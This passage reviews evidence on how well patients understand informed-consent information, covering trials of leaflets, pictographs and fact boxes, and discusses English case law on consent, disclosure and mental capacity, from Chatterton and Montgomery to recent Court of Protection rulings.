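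Tam and colleagues also found that understanding had not improved over 30 years. It varied with participants' age and education, how ill they were, and the phase and location of the trial.

The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarizes 14 systematic reviews, including Tam's, and the findings of some of the others differ from Tam's. A 2009 review found that in four of eight studies at least 91% of participants understood randomization well. A 2012 review found that reported understanding of side effects varied widely with how researchers framed the questions. In a 2014 review, 78% of the studies used tests that the investigators had devised themselves. Tam's 52% for randomization is therefore an average over tests of very different difficulty.

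### Newer surveys

*The reality of informed consent*, a later systematic review from 2021, found lower overall comprehension than Tam and colleagues had. More than half of participants understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw, but only a small minority clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to. Placebos, randomization and risks were again among the topics participants understood poorly.

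Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, questioned 18 people within three days of their joining a heart-attack trial. Twelve had agreed after hearing a script in the ambulance, and six had given written consent. Both groups knew what consent was for, averaging 92 (verbal) and 100 (written) out of 100. They scored lower on the purpose of the study (42 and 67) and randomization (38 and 50), and both groups averaged only 25 on blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment.

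Kashur and colleagues conclude that patients adequately understood most core components but struggled with questions that required attention to detail. That description fits blinding fairly well, but not the purpose of a study, which is hardly a detail. There were too few patients for the difference between the written and spoken versions to mean much.

*Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* (Atal, Dunne and colleagues, 2018) reports on a trial in Ireland that compared the drug metformin with a placebo in women who had developed diabetes during pregnancy. The 15 women who completed the questionnaire understood randomization and their right to withdraw, but did poorly on questions about whether the treatment was standard and whether the trial added any risk. The researchers also sat in on the consent meetings, where 12 of 20 women asked whether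 the drug was safe for the baby. One participant said she hoped to get the placebo, and another said she hoped to get metformin. These remarks suggest that both women understood well what randomization would mean for them, which a questionnaire might not detect.

### What the tests reward

Joffe's group and Atal's group both used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC. In its first part, participants say whether they agree with, disagree with or are unsure of each statement about the trial. A correct answer scores 100 points, "unsure" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0. Researchers then average the points across topics. Participants don't have to recall the size of any risk, so the QuIC mostly tests whether they understood the meaning rather than whether they can repeat the details. But they only have to recognize the right answer, so someone could agree that "there may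 not be direct medical benefit to me" because it sounds like the consent form, without having thought about what it implies.

People also tend to agree with statements they are given, which may explain part of the poor results. Joffe and colleagues gave full figures for five statements. On the two where the right answer was to agree, 71% and 75% of patients answered correctly, compared with only 26%, 30% and 37% on the three where it was to disagree. But between 71% and 82% of the staff, evidently protected by knowing the subject, correctly disagreed with the same three statements, so the tendency can't be the whole explanation.

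The scoring makes understanding look better than it is. A participant who answers "unsure" to everything scores 50, and one who knows half the answers and is unsure of the rest scores 75. *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, a 2014 study of women in a Japanese trial of breast cancer screening, reported an average of 78.2. Yet only 14.6% of the women answered correctly on the experimental nature of the study and 14.1% on its potential risks or discomforts. A participant can therefore score well without understanding something essential. The wording may partly explain the first of these results. The English version of the statement said that all tests in the trial "are standardized", and a woman might reasonably agree if she took it to mean that every clinic did the tests the same way.

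The MacArthur treatment interview (MacCAT-T) is harder to pass by recognition, because patients have to explain the information in their own words. Assessors who require a paraphrase give credit for meaning, but they have to judge whether the paraphrase is good enough, and a patient who has just heard the explanation may partly succeed by repeating it. The MacCAT-T helps to show whether a patient has the capacity to decide, while the QuIC tests what a participant understood from a particular consent process. A patient could therefore do well in the interview and still have misunderstood a consent form they signed earlier.

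### Feeling informed

In the second part of the QuIC, participants rate their own understanding from 1 to 5, and researchers convert the average to a score out of 100. Atal and colleagues' participants averaged 92 on this part and 72 on the tested part. The 20-point gap does not by itself show overconfidence, because the scales are not comparable. A self-rating of 92 means that the women rated their understanding at about 4.7 out of 5, not that they expected to answer 92% of the questions correctly.

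Joffe and colleagues' results are more informative because they show whether patients who felt well informed knew more. These patients did tend to know more, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.25 between self-rated and tested understanding. The staff's ratings of how well each patient understood the trial were also only weakly related to that patient's score. Ninety percent of the patients were satisfied with the consent process. So asking people whether they have understood, as many doctors do at the end of a consultation, is a poor way to find out.

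### What surveys cannot show

A wrong answer can mean that nobody explained the point properly, that the patient misunderstood it, or that they understood it and later forgot. Researchers usually can't tell which, because few of them watch the consent conversation as Atal and colleagues did. In the studies Tam and colleagues collected, some researchers questioned participants immediately after they consented, while others waited years. Joffe and colleagues found no relation between the delay and patients' scores, which is some evidence that forgetting was not the main problem in their survey.

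Some patients may have heard the bad news but been unable to accept it, a possibility Kashur and colleagues raise about side effects. Others may have decided to leave the matter to someone they trust. One woman in the Irish study said she had "faith in my consultant" and would be confident if he was happy for her to take part. Schwartz accepts that a patient can make an informed decision to rely on the doctor's recommendation, as long as they know there is a difficult choice. A questionnaire about the trial won't distinguish such a patient from one who never realized there was a choice.

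Surveys also don't usually show whether knowing the truth would have changed anyone's decision. About two-thirds of Joffe's patients had at most a 10% chance of surviving five years free of disease, by their doctors' estimate. Many of them might have joined the trial even if they had known that the treatment was unproven.

A person who scores poorly on a comprehension test might have understood a better explanation, so a low score does not show that they lacked the capacity to consent. This is why researchers have run randomized trials of clearer forms and longer conversations.

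### Experts who would not enforce their own list

Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt (2019), in a study described by Millum and Bromwich, looked at consent to biobanks, which store samples and data for future research. A panel of experts from several disciplines first agreed on the facts that a person must understand to give valid consent, counting agreement by at least 70% of the panel as consensus. The experts then saw data from potential participants, a third of whom did not understand everything on the list even after reviewing the information and retaking the test.

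On several items on the list, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude someone who had failed to understand the item. By the panel's own 70% rule, there was no consensus for enforcing those items. If the list had stated what valid consent requires, the experts should have excluded these people.

The experts may have put too much on the list, or they may have thought that excluding willing people from fairly harmless research was worse than enrolling them with an imperfect understanding. If the second explanation is right, they might be stricter about a cancer trial. In interviews, many felt it would be ethical to enroll these people but could not reconcile this with their own views on informed consent. Some wondered whether there are things that researchers must disclose but participants need not understand.

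## Randomized trials of shorter and gist-based information

Researchers randomly assign people different versions of the same information, then test them to see whether a better explanation helps them understand what they are agreeing to. Some trials score gist and verbatim detail separately, so they can also show whether teaching people the gist makes them learn less of the detail.

### How trials score the two kinds of understanding

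Alan Tait and colleagues asked 4,685 parents to imagine that their child might join a trial comparing the standard drug for pain after surgery with one that had been proven in adults but not in children. According to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2020), parents had adequate gist understanding if they correctly answered at least three of four questions about how the drugs differed, and adequate verbatim understanding if they correctly answered at least five of seven questions about the actual frequencies.

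Hawley, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2008) used similar questions about two heart pills in *The impact of the format of graphical presentation on health-related knowledge*. One gist question was which pill made bypass surgery less likely. A verbatim question was how many of 100 people who took Pill B would need the surgery.

The table applies questions of this kind to Tait's two drugs, with invented figures and an invented mother.

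| Question | Correct answer | Mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Gist** | | |
| Which drug relieves pain in more children? | A | A |
| Which drug causes more itching? | A | A |
| Which drug slows breathing more often? | A | A |
| Which is more common, itching or slowed breathing? | Itching | Itching |
| **Verbatim detail (per 100 children)** | | |
| Pain relieved with drug A | 80 | 90 |
| Pain relieved with drug B | 70 | 75 |
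| Itching with drug A | 30 | 30 |
| Itching with drug B | 20 | 25 |
| Slowed breathing with drug A | 4 | 10 |
| Slowed breathing with drug B | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer cases of slowed breathing with drug B | 3 | 9 |

She gets four out of four on gist and two out of seven on verbatim detail, so she would pass the gist test and fail the verbatim test. Suppose she chooses drug B because it is safer. On her figures, 15 more children in every 100 go without pain relief and 9 fewer have slowed breathing, or about 1.7 children in pain for each breathing problem avoided. The true figures are 10 and 3, or about 3.3 children in pain for each problem avoided. If she would accept two children in pain for each problem avoided but not three, she has chosen the wrong drug by her own values (leaving the itching aside), despite her perfect gist score.

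Answers to gist questions are also much easier to guess than exact figures. If each of four questions has two possible answers, someone guessing at random has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. A higher pass rate for gist than for verbatim detail therefore doesn't prove that people grasp gist more easily.

### Text, tables and pictures

Tait's group randomly assigned parents to receive the information as text, tables or pictographs, which use rows of small symbols to show how many people out of 100 an outcome affects. Parents who saw pictographs were more likely to have adequate gist understanding and adequate verbatim understanding. Both results held whether or not the parents were comfortable with numbers.

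*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, a review of 54 interventions, reports pass rates of 49% for text, 45% for tables and 67% for pictographs. These are evidently the verbatim results, since the test had seven questions. Pictographs improved both gist understanding and memory or use of the details, although a third of the parents who saw them still failed the verbatim test.

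Pictographs also made parents see the risks as lower and the benefits as higher. This change could be a correction, if parents had been exaggerating the risks, or a bias. The comprehension scores support the first explanation but can't rule out the second, because a parent can report a figure correctly and still worry about it too much or too little.

Hawley and colleagues compared six formats. Their 2,412 participants imagined having partly clogged heart arteries and read about two pills that might spare them bypass surgery but could cause headaches and nausea. Participants passed the gist test if they answered both questions correctly, and the verbatim test if at least three of their four answers were within two points of the right figure.

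| Format | Adequate verbatim knowledge | Adequate gist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 67% | 57% |
| Bar graph | 62% | 59% |
| Pictograph | 58% | 65% |
| Modified pictograph | 49% | 61% |
| Modified pie chart | 46% | 64% |
| Pie chart | 18% | 68% |

The format that did best on verbatim detail did worst on gist, and vice versa. Compared with tables, pie charts scored 11 percentage points higher on gist but 49 points lower on detail, which seems a poor trade-off. Pictographs scored 8 points higher on gist and 9 points lower on detail. Teaching the gist can therefore reduce understanding of detail, but how much depends heavily on how it is taught.

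Later research suggests that pictographs help less than Tait's results imply. In one of two trials reported in *Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information*, people who saw pictographs about ear infections scored 4.25 on average, compared with 3.71 for those who saw text alone. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and health literacy, the gap shrank to 0.40 and no longer met their threshold for statistical significance.

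### When every option has a drawback

Tait's group also varied the risks and benefits of the new drug. In one version, it relieved pain better and had lower risks. In the other three, parents had to give up some pain relief in return for lower risk. Parents understood both the gist and the verbatim details better when there was no trade-off, and they were also more willing to let their child take part.

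Coyle and colleagues suggest that parents looked more closely at an offer with several gains. A simpler explanation for the gist result is that when one drug is better on every outcome, a parent who has noticed only that can answer every comparison correctly. With a trade-off, the parent has to remember which drug is better on which outcome. This explains the better verbatim scores less well. Whichever explanation is right, parents understood least when they had to weigh benefits against risks, which is also when a misunderstanding is most likely to change a decision.

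### Shorter consent forms

In another study, Tait's group gave each of 640 parents one of 16 versions of a consent document, which used different combinations of five techniques: an eighth-grade reading level, bigger type, graphics, a spoken explanation and fewer pages. Parents who got all five scored 75% better on risks and benefits than parents who got only one. Parents were also 71% less likely to understand documents that were a few pages longer. These are relative figures for overall understanding, so they don't show how much of the gain was in gist and how much in detail.

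A 2023 trial at a children's hospital in Montreal had less encouraging results for simplified consent forms. Each parent had 24 hours to read either a standard or a simplified form for an imaginary trial of a diabetes drug, then answered 25 questions without the form. Of the 150 parents who answered, 135 had read the whole form. Among these, 55.7% of the simplified group and 46.2% of the standard group reached the pass mark of 19. A gap this large would often occur by chance if the forms worked equally well (p = 0.303). The average scores were almost the same, at 17.87 and 17.75.

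The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in pass rates. A rough 95% confidence interval from their results runs from 7 points in favor of the standard form to 26 points in favor of the simplified one.

The English version of the simplified form had 4,459 words instead of 8,110, but it still ran to 17 pages and required an 11th- or 12th-grade reading level. More than 1,400 of those words were in legal clauses that the researchers could not change. The researchers also didn't answer questions about the form. The trial therefore lacked easier reading and a spoken explanation, two of the techniques that Tait's group combined.

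More than half of the parents in both groups failed six questions, which covered the procedures, the side effects, the alternatives, and the main benefits and purpose of the study. Much of this is gist, so although the researchers cut nearly half the words without any measurable loss of understanding, the shorter text still didn't get the main points across.

Trials with children and adolescents have had mixed results too. *Improving assent in health research* (Soll, Guraiib and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of assent, the agreement that researchers seek from minors alongside a parent's consent. In a study about an HIV vaccine, a reorganized form with simpler text and illustrations raised the average score from 71.7% to 80.5%. In another, children who read a 16-page picture booklet averaged 71.8%, compared with 78.5% for a two-page standard form, but more of the booklet readers got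 every answer right (34.7% against 22.1%). The booklet and the standard form covered different studies, one of which may have been harder to understand.

Adding a summary to a long form does not necessarily help. *Permission form synopses to improve parents' understanding of research* describes a trial in which some parents of newborns also got a one-page cover sheet with the critical information. Among the 32 parents in the trial, those who got the sheet understood about as much as those who did not. The trial was small enough to have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the idea that adding a summary is enough.

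Giving people fewer things to compare may work better than cutting words. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people understood pictographs of two treatments significantly better than pictographs of four. But whoever removes treatments has to choose carefully, because if one of the two missing treatments would have suited a patient best, the patient may understand the whole page and still lack a decisive detail.

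### A leaflet written to convey the gist

In *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') … leaflet*, Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) describe a leaflet they based on fuzzy-trace theory for England's bowel cancer screening program. People in the program receive a kit at home that tests for hidden blood in their stool, and they usually decide whether to use it without talking to a doctor. The team consulted cancer specialists about what information was essential, removed ambiguous or inessential ideas, and added verbal labels to the numbers, such as "most people (98 out of 100)".

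The team tested drafts on 28 people, a few at a time, and required at least 80% of readers to answer each of eight true-or-false statements correctly. In the first round, too many readers thought that an abnormal result always meant cancer. The team added a sentence saying that it did not, but too many readers in the second round made the same mistake. The team then wrote that for most people the follow-up test would show no bowel cancer, and changed the layout. The third group met the 80% standard. Even experts who set out to convey the gist can fail, and this team found that out only by testing its drafts.

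*The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* (Smith, Raine and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomized trial in which everyone got the standard 16-page booklet and half also got a three-page gist-based leaflet. Of those who got the leaflet, 95.2% had adequate gist knowledge, compared with 90.9% of those who got only the booklet. Their average scores were 7.81 and 7.59 out of 9, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

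The pass mark was only five correct answers out of nine, so someone who flipped a coin for each true-or-false statement would pass half the time. People could also pass without knowing that the test can miss cancer, a point only 68.5% of respondents got right. Most people scored well above the pass mark, so the leaflet had little room to improve results.

The leaflet might have helped more among people who didn't reply. It was meant especially for people who struggle with written information. The researchers sent materials to 4,452 people, but only 964 returned usable answers, and the response was highest at the most affluent of the four medical practices. The trial also doesn't show whether the leaflet could replace the booklet, since everyone got the booklet and nobody was tested on verbatim detail.

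BRCA Gist is an online tutor, based on fuzzy-trace theory, that teaches women about genetic testing for breast cancer risk through a dialogue. Smith and colleagues cite a randomized evaluation of it by Christopher Wolfe's group as evidence that emphasizing the right gist can improve comprehension. But a tutor also gives people practice and feedback, so even if it worked better than ordinary written information, that would not show that the gist content alone was responsible.

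A more targeted approach is to correct particular misunderstandings. In one of the studies that Soll and colleagues reviewed, 120 people aged 16 to 19 read a consent form for an imaginary HIV vaccine trial. Some also got a brochure that stated and rebutted common misconceptions. They scored 80.2% on average, compared with 72.1% for those who read only the form, with significant gains on randomization and side effects. Scores on topics the brochure left out didn't change significantly. People can learn a specific piece of gist without understanding the rest any less, but correcting one misconception doesn't improve their understanding of other topics.

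### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table of a treatment's benefits and harms. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, gave 227 people in Berlin a fact box on antibiotics for acute bronchitis, with the results shown as frequencies (so many people out of 100), percentages or bar charts. The researchers asked nine verbatim and five gist questions and found almost no difference between the formats on either type.

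All three groups had a fact box, so this result does not show whether fact boxes are better than ordinary text. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) compared the two with 2,305 UK residents in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. According to Aubertin and colleagues, participants in that trial understood the fact box better than the text after six weeks.

The Berlin participants could also look at the box while they answered, so their verbatim scores measured whether they could find a figure, which is easier than remembering it. Less educated participants scored lower on verbatim detail with percentages and bar charts, but no lower on gist. The researchers considered the verbatim differences small, and the sample included few people with little education. Still, one would expect this pattern if a gist standard excluded fewer people than a verbatim one.

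### Words without numbers

Even if people decide from gist, they may still need numbers to judge the risk of side effects. In an experiment that Coyle and colleagues review, Berry and Hochhauser asked 96 people to imagine joining a trial of a drug for a skin condition. Half saw the European Union's verbal labels for side effects, such as "common" or "rare", and half saw the same labels with their numerical ranges, such as 1–10% for "common". People who saw only words estimated their chance of side effects to be about three times as high as the others did. They also saw the drug as riskier and less beneficial, and were less willing to join the trial.

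Both groups understood from the words that a common side effect was more likely than a rare one. Without numbers, though, they had to estimate the risks themselves, and their estimates were too high. Some who refused might have done so because they took a word to mean a greater risk than it did.

Words can also exaggerate a benefit. In another experiment in the review, 584 people considered a trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. One group read that there was "some but very small chance" of benefit, and the other read that benefit was "not guaranteed". The second group estimated a significantly higher chance of improving. "Not guaranteed" leaves out the gist because it is true both of a treatment that works 1% of the time and of one that works 90% of the time.

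Numbers alone don't prevent misunderstanding. When researchers asked 50 patients what statements in a cancer trial's consent form meant, a third misinterpreted "unlikely", but 54% misinterpreted a statement that a cancer responds to radiation in 10% of cases. The English leaflet put the number beside a plain label, which seems better than using either alone. The label helps people who struggle with numbers, and the number limits how loosely readers can interpret the label.

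### Requiring the right answers

Researchers can also require people to show that they understand before going ahead. Friedman and colleagues tried this in 2016 with 568 gay and bisexual adolescents who were considering an online survey. Some got only the study information, while others also had to answer two or seven questions about it correctly before they could take part. Soll and colleagues report average scores on the final test of 63% without the requirement, 92.5% with two questions and 93% with seven.

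This is a far larger gain than any of the leaflets achieved, but the final test reused questions that the adolescents had already had to answer correctly, so some may have remembered the answers. Significantly fewer adolescents also completed the assent process when they had to answer questions, and that alone could raise the average. For example, if 60 of 100 adolescents would score 90% and the other 40 would score 22.5%, the average would be 63%. If those 40 all gave up, the average would rise to 90% without anyone learning anything.

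Losing those 40 might still be right if they had misunderstood something essential, but it would be harder to defend if they understood the survey well enough and left because the questions were tedious. The experts on biobank consent faced the same problem when they declined to exclude people who had failed items on the experts' own list. A required question makes most sense when a wrong answer would be a good reason to stop the person from taking part, which is a much stricter test than whether the fact is useful to know.

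### From knowledge to choices

Better test scores matter mainly if they lead people to choose what suits them. Hawley and colleagues asked participants which pill they would take, and 73% chose Pill B, which greatly reduced the need for surgery but caused slightly more side effects. People with adequate gist knowledge had about three times the odds of choosing it, and people with adequate verbatim knowledge had 1.85 times the odds. This is some of the most direct evidence that gist knowledge matters more than verbatim knowledge for decisions.

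But the researchers randomized which format people received, not how well they understood it. People who read carefully may have been more likely both to understand the gist and to choose Pill B. The researchers also decided which pill was superior, so someone who dreads nausea enough to accept a higher chance of surgery could understand everything, choose Pill A, and be counted as having chosen badly.

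Willingness to join a trial is an even worse measure of a good choice. In an experiment with 148 people, researchers described a trial of extra oxygen during surgery in three ways. When they described it as nearly free of risk and pain, 64% agreed to take part, compared with 35% when they stressed pain and 26% when they stressed risk. People responded to the gist they were given, which was right only if that gist was accurate.

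Wording can also sway people when the facts stay the same, as it did in the disease problem. Researchers told 284 people about a heart drug expected to help 95 people out of 100. When they described the benefits as gains in survival, 35% agreed to join the trial, compared with 59% when they described them in terms of deaths and 62% when they used both descriptions. The choices therefore can't all have reflected settled values. But Coyle and colleagues warn that many of the statements were vague. All seven studies in their review used imaginary trials, in which nobody had to live with the decision.

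Decision aids, which help people compare options and work out what matters to them, aim more directly at choices that fit a person's values. Colombo and colleagues summarize a review that found only two trials of such aids for people deciding whether to join a clinical trial, with a total of 290 participants. The effects on knowledge and how conflicted people felt were uncertain. People who used the aids regretted their decision slightly less, but the evidence was low quality, and regret can depend on how things turn out as well as how well a person chose. A better test would be to ask people beforehand how much pain relief they would give up to avoid a breathing problem, then check whether the drug they picked matched their answer.

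## What statutes and courts require an approver to understand

The researchers in these trials chose their own pass marks, and a badly chosen one did little harm to the people who took the tests. A badly chosen legal standard can do more harm. If legislators and judges require too little understanding, an approval can be legally valid even when it meant nothing to the person who gave it. If they require too much, patients lose the right to decide for themselves, and doctors face lawsuits for treating people who said yes. English judges have set different requirements for different purposes.

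### Consent in "broad terms"

A doctor in England who touches a capable adult without consent commits battery, even if the treatment succeeds. The leading ruling on how much the patient must know is *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981). *Valid consent to Medical Treatment* (Cave, 2020) recounts that Mrs Chatterton had an operation to relieve intractable pain. The surgeon performed it competently, but it left her leg permanently immobile. She sued for battery and negligence because nobody had warned her of this risk.

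The patient's battery claim failed in *Chatterton v Gerson*. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's account of the case, consent is real if the patient was "informed in broad terms of the nature of the procedure which is intended", unless the doctor withheld information in bad faith. A claim that the doctor failed to mention risks must be brought in negligence, the law of careless harm. Her negligence claim also failed, because she did not prove that she would have refused the procedure if warned.

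The "in broad terms" standard is lower than the gist standard, though the two sound alike. Someone who knows that a surgeon will open their neck to clear an artery has given real consent, even if they believe the operation cannot cause a stroke. The risk of stroke is part of the gist of the decision, but not of the nature of the procedure. Cave thinks the battery threshold is arguably too low, and suggests that judges have been reluctant to raise it because battery can also be a crime.

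### Which risks a doctor must disclose

The UK Supreme Court set a much higher standard for disclosure in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. There was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, partly because she expected Montgomery would then ask for a Caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with cerebral palsy.

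The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The justices refused to reduce materiality to a percentage, and the facts of the case help explain why. The chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck was 9–10%, but the chance that this would lead to cerebral palsy or death was below 0.1%. Both figures were accurate, but they conveyed different gists. A woman who heard only the smaller figure might think a vaginal birth was safe, whereas one who heard the larger would expect a real possibility of a frightening emergency. The justices added that "bombarding the patient with technical information" does not fulfill the doctor's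 duty.

The teacher in Schwartz's example, who lost her voice after thyroid surgery, would have a much better claim in negligence than in battery. She knew what the operation was, so her consent was real, but a 4% risk to the voice is significant to someone who teaches for a living. She would still have to show that she would have refused the surgery if she had known about the risk. Doctors therefore have to disclose more than the details that would change a patient's decision, but patients usually get compensation only if the missing detail would have changed theirs.

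A patient who would have accepted the treatment even if warned of its risks usually gets no damages for the failure to warn. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), the Court of Appeal refused to award separate damages for the loss of an informed choice. Cave explains that one reason was that a failure to warn does not invalidate the patient's consent.

Patients may also decline to hear about the risks. Cave doubts that they can decline the basic facts, since a person cannot consent to an operation on their left leg without knowing that someone proposes to operate on it. Some official guidance blurs this distinction. The NHS website, for example, said that consent is valid only if it is informed, and that informed patients have all the information about risks and alternatives. A doctor who took this literally might press frightening information on someone who had asked not to hear it.

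### What a patient must be able to understand

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test of capacity in England and Wales. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

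The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding at all.

Assessors must start by presuming that the person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide. A person who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as able to understand. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity, so forgetting the 2% stroke risk a week later does not mean a patient lacked it. The Act does not apply to carelessness, so a healthy manager who approves an AI agent's plan without reading it has capacity, however little they understood.

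The capacity test covers more information than the battery test. A patient with dementia who cannot understand that surgery might cause a stroke may therefore lack capacity, which would make their consent invalid, while a patient with no impairment who never learned of the risk gives valid consent. Because the Act concerns what people can understand, a vulnerable patient may have to demonstrate understanding that nobody checks in other patients.

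Cave argues that *Montgomery*, a ruling on disclosure, does not necessarily raise the bar for capacity too. An inability to understand a material risk matters only if it leaves the person unable to make the decision. But the ruling has had some influence. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Relevant Information for Different Categories of Decisions* when they advise assessors to tailor information about risks to the individual patient.

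### Salient and peripheral details

Judges have limited how much vulnerable people must understand by distinguishing *salient* details, which matter to the decision, from *peripheral* ones. In *LBL v RYJ & Anor*, Macur (2010) considered an 18-year-old with epilepsy and significant learning disabilities who was happy at her residential school. Her mother wanted to move her and argued that her daughter could not make decisions about her own education.

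Macur had no doubt that the young woman would be unable to compare one-to-one teaching at another school with one-to-five teaching at her own. But the young woman only had to decide whether to leave a school where she felt happy and secure, not design an education, and she could understand and weigh the salient details of that decision. Macur held that requiring more would set a higher standard for her than for other people her age whose capacity nobody questioned.

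This is close to the gist standard, but salience depends on how much a piece of information matters to the decision, whereas gist and verbatim detail differ in how precisely a person understands it. A patient might understand the salient risk of stroke from neck surgery as "this could cause a stroke" or as "a 2% chance of stroke". An exact detail can also be salient, like the name of the contracts folder in the shared-drive plan. An assessor therefore has to decide both what the person must understand and how precisely.

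*Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) dealt with how precise a patient's understanding must be. 39 Essex Chambers' account of the case describes a woman with paranoid schizophrenia and diabetes whose gangrenous foot had eventually come away from her leg. Surgeons wanted to remove part of the leg to reduce the chance of infection, but she was generally against it. The judge, Peter Jackson, found that she had the capacity to decide.

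Jackson held that the patient needed only a "broad, general understanding" of the kind expected from the population at large. Ruck Keene and colleagues quote his remark that even her doctors would not claim to understand every piece of information about her situation. He also warned against mistaking indecision or avoidance for incapacity, because both are common ways of coping with an unpleasant choice.

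The comparison with the general population is better read as requiring a patient to be able to understand what ordinary people can understand when someone explains it properly, rather than what they happen to believe after a rushed consultation. Most of the heart patients in the study that HealthDay described wrongly expected a cure. If ordinary beliefs set the standard, a patient could make the same mistake and still pass.

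### The six items in *North Bristol*

Mr Justice MacDonald worked through these principles in *North Bristol NHS Trust v R* (2023), which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* quotes at length. R was a pregnant prisoner whose baby had been growing poorly since the 28th week. Her doctors thought that only a Caesarean was consistent with safe practice. R had not refused one, but all but one of the clinicians doubted that she had the capacity to decide.

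MacDonald first had to define the decision. The Official Solicitor, who acts for people who cannot conduct a court case themselves, proposed asking whether R should carry the baby to natural childbirth or have it delivered earlier, and if earlier, whether by induction or Caesarean. MacDonald found this too broad because the doctors could offer only one clinically safe course, and defined the decision as whether to have the Caesarean they recommended. R still had to be able to understand what would happen if she waited for labor, but as a consequence of refusing the Caesarean rather than as one of several options.

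MacDonald then considered what an ordinary person whose doctor recommended a Caesarean would ask, such as why the doctor wants to do it, what the alternatives are, and whether it is safe for her and the baby. He derived six items of relevant information from such questions. The answers in the table are invented examples that show how little precision is needed.

| What R had to be able to understand | An answer at the level of gist |
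|---|---|
| Why the doctors proposed a Caesarean, and that they recommended it | "The baby isn't growing properly, and they think this is safest." |
| What it involves, including who does it and where, how long it takes, the cut, pain relief and recovery | "Doctors at the hospital will numb me, cut my tummy open and take the baby out. I'll be sore for weeks." |
| Its benefits and risks for her | "I won't go through labor, but I could bleed a lot or get an infection." |
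| Its benefits and risks for the baby | "The baby has a better chance, but might need help after coming early." |
| The benefits and risks for her of waiting for labor | "I might not need an operation, but I might end up having one in an emergency." |
| The benefits and risks for the baby of waiting | "The baby would have longer inside me, but could die there." |

R had told one doctor that a Caesarean meant cutting open her tummy to deliver the baby. This was a correct gist of the procedure and close to what *Chatterton* requires a patient to know. But it covered only part of the second item, and it left out both why she might want the operation and what could happen without it.

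MacDonald found that R lacked capacity because she could not retain the information long enough to use or weigh it, not because she had given too few correct answers. She could sometimes understand the information in a limited way. He accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that she probably had a learning disability, and found that this caused her inability to retain and use the information. He authorized the Caesarean as being in her best interests. The operation went smoothly, and the baby was born in good condition.

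Understanding six items can still be gist understanding, because a person can understand all of them without remembering any numbers. But the gist has to cover the procedure, the reasons for it and the consequences of refusing, and it has to connect them. Someone who could give all six answers but could not see that the operation was safer for the baby would have missed the main reason for having it.

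The second item comes closest to verbatim detail, because MacDonald's wording includes the operation's duration and the extent of the incision. An assessor could turn this into a memory test by asking how many minutes the operation takes or how long the cut is. That would conflict with MacDonald's statement in the same ruling that a person does not have to consider every last piece of information.

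Mental Capacity Law and Policy compares his list with guidance on planned Caesareans from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and finds strong similarities but incomplete overlap. It also points out that doctors may overlook a tension between capacity law, which pushes them to keep the relevant information to a minimum, and negligence law, which pushes them to give as much as possible. They can satisfy both by offering the fuller information but testing capacity only on the salient part.

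MacDonald also asked assessors to record how they had conveyed the relevant information and with what result. The brief records in R's case made it hard to tell how much anyone had explained to her. Most of the surveys of consent had the same weakness.

### Later rulings

Courts have continued to resist longer lists. In *Re EE* (2024), which Ruck Keene and colleagues summarize, a judge had to decide what a woman taking antipsychotic medication needed to understand to make decisions about contraception. If she became pregnant and kept taking the medication, her newborn could have withdrawal symptoms. The judge did not require her to understand this risk because the effects on the baby would not be severe or grave, and warned against requiring her to foresee more risks than a woman with undoubted capacity would. The seriousness of a consequence therefore helps determine whether it is salient.

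In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v RKG & Anor*, Theis (2026) set out and approved a summary of the current principles. Under these principles, courts should not overcomplicate the relevant information, and a person needs to understand and weigh only the salient factors. The Supreme Court said in a 2021 ruling that nobody should have to carry out a more "refined analysis" than people with full capacity typically do.

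The patient in that case failed even this modest test. RKG was 37 weeks pregnant and had HIV and paranoid schizophrenia. She insisted that she did not have HIV and that the tests were wrong or fabricated. She refused HIV medication, and she wanted a water birth to avoid the risks of surgery. One of her doctors estimated that a planned Caesarean would roughly halve the chance of her passing HIV to the baby during birth.

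RKG wanted a healthy baby and knew that surgery carried risks, both sensible considerations in choosing how to give birth. But she could not weigh the danger of an infection she was convinced she did not have. Several professionals had explained it to her repeatedly, so a better leaflet was unlikely to help. In 2021, when her medication was working, she had accepted both HIV treatment and the need for a Caesarean, and her doctors had considered her capable of deciding.

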